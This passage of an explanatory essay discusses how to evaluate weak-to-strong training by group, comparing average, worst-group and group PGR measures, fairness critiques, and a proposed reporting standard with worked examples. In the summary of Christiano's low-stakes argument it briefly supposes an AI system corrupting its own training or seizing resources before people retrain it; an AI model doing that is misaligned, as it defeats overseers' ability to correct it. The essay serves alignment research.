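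In 10,000 cases, the lopsided student makes 285 mistakes on the majority and 350 on the minority. The even student makes 475 and 200, which is 190 more majority mistakes and 150 fewer minority ones. The even student is therefore the better choice only if a minority mistake is more than 1.27 times as bad as a majority mistake.

Premise 2 is much stronger than this example requires, because it rules out any trade-off. A milder version would give extra weight to mistakes on minority groups, and there are often reasons to do so. The rare cases may be the dangerous ones, such as snow for a driving model, or the mistakes may harm the same people every time. But mistakes on a rare group can also do little harm, such as when a photo album mislabels a few pelicans.

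Paul Christiano's essay *Low Stakes Alignment* gives a more general reason to stay with the average. Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. In such a situation, only a system's average behaviour matters, taken over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. When the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the losses add up to much. This requires that no AI system can corrupt its own training or seize resources before people retrain it.

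Christiano also states the condition formally. Let $\rho$ be the most that a single decision can cost, $k$ the number of decisions made before new data can affect the system, and $T$ the total number of decisions. The goal is for the total loss, compared with a system that always acts as intended, to be at most of order

$$\rho k \sqrt{T}$$

The square root means the permitted loss per decision shrinks over time. Suppose a wrong answer adds 1 unit of loss, $k$ is 100 and the constant in front is 1. The system may then lose 100,000 units over the first million decisions, which is 0.1 per decision. Over 100 million decisions, the permitted loss falls to 0.01 per decision.

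The lopsided student fails this standard. If the strong ceiling, with 98% accuracy on the majority and 80% on the minority, counts as the system that acts as intended, the student makes 3.45 more mistakes than it should in every 100 decisions. Over 100 million decisions, that adds up to 3.45 million extra mistakes, 2.5 million of them on the minority, when the limit is 1 million. When stakes are low, a temporary failure on a rare group is acceptable, but a permanent one keeps adding to the loss.

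Whether the failure is temporary depends on the labels used for retraining. Christiano's argument starts from a perfect objective, one that measures exactly how good each decision was. In weak-to-strong training, the only labels are the supervisor's. If the supervisor labels every pelican in a forest a landbird, retraining on more forest pelicans with those labels will teach the student the same mistake. The low-stakes argument therefore supports using average accuracy where trusted corrections arrive during use, for instance when users fix the labels in their photo albums. It gives much less support for doing so in the problem that motivated weak-to-strong research, where people can't reliably tell which answers are wrong.

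Christiano adds that a world in which every decision is low-stakes could still be very risky. If people can't understand what AI systems are doing, the situation could get worse in thousands of small steps, none of which looks alarming.

### Whether the list contains the right groups

A student can do well on every listed group and still fail on one that nobody listed. The popular-answer shortcut in the study by Wen and colleagues is an example, because they had not thought to separate popular answers from unpopular ones.

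There is also evidence that success with one list is a poor predictor of success with another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compares the worst-group accuracies of many training methods on different data sets. Results on Waterbirds correlate only mildly with those on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and negatively with those on NICO++, another benchmark for spurious cues. The best method on Waterbirds is the second-worst on NICO++. The methods' scores vary about as much on one data set as on the other (standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 points), so a ceiling effect doesn't explain the disagreement. These were not weak-to-strong experiments, but their results make it risky to call a student "robust" based on Waterbirds alone.

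The objection weakens good results more than bad ones. A group's accuracy is a weighted average of its subgroups' accuracies, so at least one subgroup does no better than the group as a whole. Dividing the groups more finely can therefore lower a model's true worst-group accuracy but never raise it. If a student scores 30% on some listed group, any finer division will still contain a group at 30% or lower, whereas a student whose lowest score is 85% might do worse on a subgroup that nobody has listed.

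*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) uses the Gender Shades study as an example. In that study, three commercial systems that classify faces by gender had higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for women overall or for darker-skinned people overall. Anyone who had looked at skin tone and gender only separately would have underestimated the problem.

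But the division into groups needs a limit, because with one example per group, every model that makes a mistake has a worst-group accuracy of 0%. A group belongs on the list if there is a reason to suspect a cue there, or if mistakes on it would do particular harm. Judging by the average still involves this choice, because the mix of the test set determines how much each group counts.

### Losses in the other groups

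Worst-group accuracy depends only on whichever group has the lowest accuracy. If a change to the lopsided student's training raised minority accuracy by 1 point and lowered majority accuracy by 10, its worst-group accuracy would improve. But in 10,000 cases, it would get 5 more minority cases right and 950 more majority cases wrong, which few people would accept.

The same problem affects training methods that minimise the worst group's loss. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) points out that one very noisy group can dominate the maximum, so that training largely neglects the rest. In an evaluation, the problem is easy to fix by also reporting the other groups' accuracies.

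Research on fairness raises a different objection. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, describe "levelling down", in which a system becomes more equal by giving its better-served groups worse results without helping the others. They illustrate it with an imaginary system for predicting lung cancer that misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. The developers can relabel some Black patients whose risk is uncertain as "high risk", which finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms. Once the false alarms become unacceptable, the developers could still narrow the gap by relabelling some uncertain white patients as "low risk", but this would only make the system miss more cancers.

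Mittelstadt and colleagues explain why this happens so often. Requiring groups to be equal doesn't set the level at which they should be equal, so developers usually look for the most accurate model that is equal enough. Changing the least certain predictions reduces accuracy the least, and every group has uncertain predictions, so the most accurate solution is to raise one group and lower the other. Enforcing equality did this in standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits. They also cite a study of computer vision in which most fairness methods reduced the true positive rate in every group.

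The group gap shrinks when the better group gets worse, which is the levelling-down objection to using it as a measure. Worst-group accuracy doesn't improve when that happens, so it gives developers no reason to level down. But it also doesn't fall until the better group's accuracy drops below the worst group's.

The distinction matters for weak-to-strong work that measures fairness by a difference between groups. In *Generalizing Trust*, Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked whether a student inherits its supervisor's fairness. They measured fairness by demographic parity, which requires a model to give positive answers equally often to two groups. During fine-tuning, they penalized any covariance between group membership and the model's answers, either for the supervisor alone or for both models. Fairness carried over best, and often increased, when both models were trained with the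 penalty.

Demographic parity doesn't depend on the correct answers. The fairness experiment used Adult, a set of census records. More than 75% of its labels are negative, according to Mittelstadt and colleagues, so a model that always answered "no" would have perfect parity and be over 75% accurate but miss every positive case in both groups. A gain in parity is therefore weak evidence that a student serves the disadvantaged group better, unless the accuracies for each group also support that conclusion.

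As an alternative, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose "minimum rate constraints", which set a minimum rate that every group must reach. Making one group worse off never helps to meet the minimum, so a loss is acceptable only if another group can't improve without it. On the Adult data, increasing the minimum rate of positive answers first raised the disadvantaged group's rate until it equalled the other group's, and then raised both together. This typically reduced accuracy more than ordinary methods did for the same degree of equality.

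In weak-to-strong training, the supervisor's accuracy on each group is a natural floor for the student's. The even student clears this floor in both groups, while the lopsided student falls 10 points short on the minority. Comparing each group with its floor also catches losses that worst-group accuracy can miss, such as when a student beats its supervisor on the supervisor's worst group but does worse than the supervisor on another. But this only tests whether training helped. A student with 41% accuracy on the minority would pass, and most users would also want a higher, absolute floor.

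Mittelstadt and colleagues still regard gaps as useful warnings that a system treats groups differently. They worry about choosing models by the gap, because a measure tends to stop working once people optimise for it. The same caution applies to worst-group accuracy if researchers choose among dozens of students by their scores on one small group.

### Groups that are hard for any model

Worst-group accuracy may be low for reasons unrelated to supervision. Some photographs are too blurred for anyone to identify the bird, and if these are concentrated in one group, that group will have the lowest accuracy however good the labels are.

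Agarwal and Zhang show how such a group can distort a choice between models. In their example, one source of numbers always produces 0.1, and another produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The task is to choose either 0.3 or 0.6 as the estimate of both sources' means, with squared error as the loss. The true means are 0.1 and 0.5, so 0.3 is the better compromise. In the table, "excess" is an estimate's loss on a source minus the lower of the two estimates' losses on that source.

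| Estimate | Loss on the constant | Loss on the coin flip | Worst loss | Worst excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Choosing the estimate with the lowest worst loss gives 0.6, because the coin flip has the highest loss for either estimate and 0.6 has a slightly lower loss on it. But 0.25 of that loss is unavoidable. Agarwal and Zhang propose comparing worst excess loss, which they call regret, instead, and this gives 0.3.

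Group PGR makes a similar correction. In the notation used earlier, where $w_g$, $s_g$ and $c_g$ are the accuracies of the supervisor, student and ceiling on group $g$,

$$\text{PGR}_g = 1 - \frac{c_g - s_g}{c_g - w_g}$$

The numerator is the student's shortfall, which corresponds to the excess loss. A student that matches a ceiling of 65% on a group of blurred photographs has a group PGR of 1, which is the right score if we want to measure how much of the strong model's ability was recovered.

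But comparing each group with the best achievable result can also go wrong, as another example from Agarwal and Zhang shows. One model has losses of 0.5 and 0.9 on two groups, and another has losses of just over 0.5 and 0.4. The lowest possible losses are 0 and 0.4, so the worst excess is 0.5 for the first model and just over 0.5 for the second. Minimizing the worst excess means choosing the first model, although it is barely better on one group and much worse on the other. Minimizing the worst loss means choosing the second model, which is more sensible here.

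A more serious problem for weak-to-strong training is that the ceiling may itself rely on the spurious cue if its training data were skewed. If the supervisor, student and ceiling score 25%, 30% and 30% on waterbirds on land, the student has a group PGR of 1 but still mislabels 70% of those birds. Group PGR is therefore the better measure of what the supervision achieved, but raw accuracy better shows whether the student is fit to use.

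*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even a model that predicts as well as its inputs allow will generally perform differently on different groups, because the groups contain different kinds of cases. The paper recommends adding a controlled comparison, which can help explain why a group's ceiling is low. The evaluator reweights the whole population so that some variable has the same distribution as in the group, then compares the reweighted score with the group's actual score. If the two are equal, that variable can account for the group's result.

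For Waterbirds, one could adapt this by comparing waterbirds on land with waterbirds on water while controlling for species. Suppose that on water, a student correctly classifies 96% of birds from easy species and 60% of birds from hard ones. Easy species make up 90% of the waterbirds on water but only 30% of those on land. The student's accuracy on water is then 92.4%, and reweighting to the species mix on land reduces it to 70.8%. If its actual accuracy on land is 62%, the difference in species mix accounts for 21.6 points of the 30.4-point gap, and the remaining 8.8 points may be due to the background.

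In experiments with census data, Pfohl and colleagues found that differences in the input variables explained more of the variation between racial groups when models predicted income than when they predicted enrolment in public health insurance. They also warn that the comparison can make a poor model look acceptable. If the student does badly on the hard species only because it saw few of them in training, controlling for species makes an avoidable failure look like natural difficulty. Weak-to-strong work can check this more directly by training another ceiling model on correct labels with the groups balanced. If this model is much more accurate on waterbirds on land than the original ceiling model, the skewed data caused the original's low accuracy there.

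### Guidance on reporting results by group

Barocas and colleagues wrote their guidance for systems that affect people, with face recognition as the main example, but much of it applies to weak-to-strong experiments.

Barocas and colleagues distinguish confirmatory evaluations, which test a hypothesis stated in advance, from exploratory ones, which look for problems. In a search for spurious cues, noticing that a student fails on unpopular correct answers is an exploratory finding. To confirm it, researchers would name that group in advance and test the student on fresh examples. Barocas and colleagues consider most well-known evaluations by group exploratory, because confirmation requires controlling for every other factor that could affect performance.

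A face-recognition study by the US standards agency NIST shows why those other factors matter. The systems failed to match photographs of Asian people more often than photographs of Black or white people, but the report notes that the cause may have been a difference in how much time had passed between each person's two photographs. The minority examples in a weak-to-strong experiment might likewise be longer, blurrier or from a different source, in which case a student's failure on them may have little to do with the suspected cue.

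Existing test sets often contain too few examples of the group being measured. Darker-skinned women made up 7.4% of one standard set of face images and 4.4% of another, so Gender Shades built its own set from photographs of members of six national parliaments. Weak-to-strong researchers can often get more examples more easily, by pasting images of birds onto new backgrounds or sampling more solutions from a model.

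Barocas and colleagues also recommend considering whether to report accuracies or error rates, citing NIST's observation that readers barely notice differences between numbers close to 100%. The lopsided student's 97% accuracy on the majority looks almost the same as the ceiling's 98%, but the student's error rate is 3% rather than 2%, which means 50% more mistakes.

Some of this guidance applies only partly to weak-to-strong experiments. Questions about consent and about who assigns people to a race or gender arise for faces or for comments that mention religious groups, but not for bird backgrounds. Barocas and colleagues also assume that evaluators have correct labels, and note that the results are meaningless if those labels are wrong in unknown ways. Weak-to-strong experiments provide correct labels by design, but evaluators won't have them in the future problem that these experiments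 stand in for. Pfohl and colleagues add that if the test data were selected in a biased way, group results and controlled comparisons can't be trusted without explicit assumptions about that bias.

### A minimum report

Each measure captures something different, so a paper on weak-to-strong training should give readers enough to calculate all of them. The list below is a proposal that combines the research and guidance on group results. The field has no agreed standard.

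1. The accuracies of the supervisor, student and ceiling in every group, with the number of test examples, an interval for each accuracy, and the number of training runs. Readers can work out every average and every version of PGR from these accuracies. The student's gain over its supervisor should have its own paired interval, because whether a group got better or worse is the most basic result.

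2. The natural average and the balanced average, both labelled as such, with each group's share of the original data. The natural average estimates how often the student will be right if the mix stays the same, and the balanced average shows how much that depends on the common groups. If the two lead to different verdicts, the abstract should mention both.

3. Group PGR wherever the recoverable gap is large enough. A rough margin of error for it is the half-width of the gain's interval divided by the gap. A reasonable rule would be to leave group PGR out when this margin exceeds 0.25, and to give the gain and the shortfall in points instead. The same applies to groups where the ceiling is no better than the supervisor.

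4. The student's accuracy on examples the supervisor got wrong, with the ceiling's accuracy on the same examples, for each group as well as overall. The overall figures can reveal copied mistakes even when nobody has identified any groups.

5. The minority's share of the supervisor's training data and of the unlabelled pool, with the size of both sets. Liu and colleagues found that the gain depends on both shares, and point out that people training a student can usually control the pool but not the data behind an existing supervisor. Words like "balanced" are too vague. In one of their experiments on the face data, the most balanced pool they could build had a 23% minority, compared with 50% for Waterbirds.

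6. How the researchers chose the groups. This includes whether they did so before seeing the results, which other groupings they tried, who or what annotated the test examples, and how often the annotations were wrong. Without this, readers can't tell a confirmed failure from the unluckiest of 50 groups.

Most of this requires no extra training, since any experiment that reports PGR already has the three models. The main extra work is annotating the test examples. Where privacy and licensing allow, researchers could also publish the correct label, the group and all three models' answers for every test example, so that others can calculate results for groups they define themselves.

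### The report for the lopsided student

Suppose the test set has 10,000 examples, and that the training data and the unlabelled pool each have a 5% minority. As before, the student only corrects mistakes on the majority (665 of them) and only adds mistakes on the minority (50). Suppose also that the ceiling is right on 780 of the supervisor's 950 majority mistakes and 210 of its 300 minority mistakes. The researchers named the two groups before training. The report would then contain these figures:

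| | Majority | Minority | Natural average | Balanced average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test examples | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 | 10,000, reweighted |
| Supervisor | 90% ± 0.6 | 40% ± 4.3 | 87.5% | 65% |
| Student | 97% ± 0.3 | 30% ± 4.0 | 93.65% | 63.5% |
| Ceiling | 98% ± 0.3 | 80% ± 3.5 | 97.1% | 89% |
| Student's gain, in points | +7 ± 0.5 | −10 ± 2.6 | +6.15 ± 0.5 | −1.5 ± 1.3 |
| PGR | 0.875 | −0.25 | 0.64 | −0.06 |
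| Student where the supervisor is wrong | 70% | 0% | 53% | – |
| Ceiling where the supervisor is wrong | 82% | 70% | 79% | – |

The rough margins for group PGR are 0.06 on the majority and 0.07 on the minority, so both figures are precise enough to report.

A fair verdict might read: "Weak-to-strong training succeeded on the majority but failed on the minority. The student recovered 64% of the gap on data with a 5% minority, but it is 10 points less accurate than its supervisor on that minority. The strong model can reach 80% on the minority with correct labels, so the group is not too hard for it. The student corrected none of the supervisor's mistakes on the minority, which suggests that it learned the supervisor's cue."

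This student is still a better choice than its supervisor for someone who expects the same mix of cases and can easily find and fix mistakes, but neither is suitable for someone who needs reliable answers on the minority cases.

The even student is the better weak-to-strong result, because it improved on its supervisor in both groups and recovered at least half of each gap. Its PGR on the balanced average would be 0.52, and its natural average accuracy is only 0.4 points lower than the lopsided student's. Its 60% accuracy on the minority group may still be too low for it to be used.
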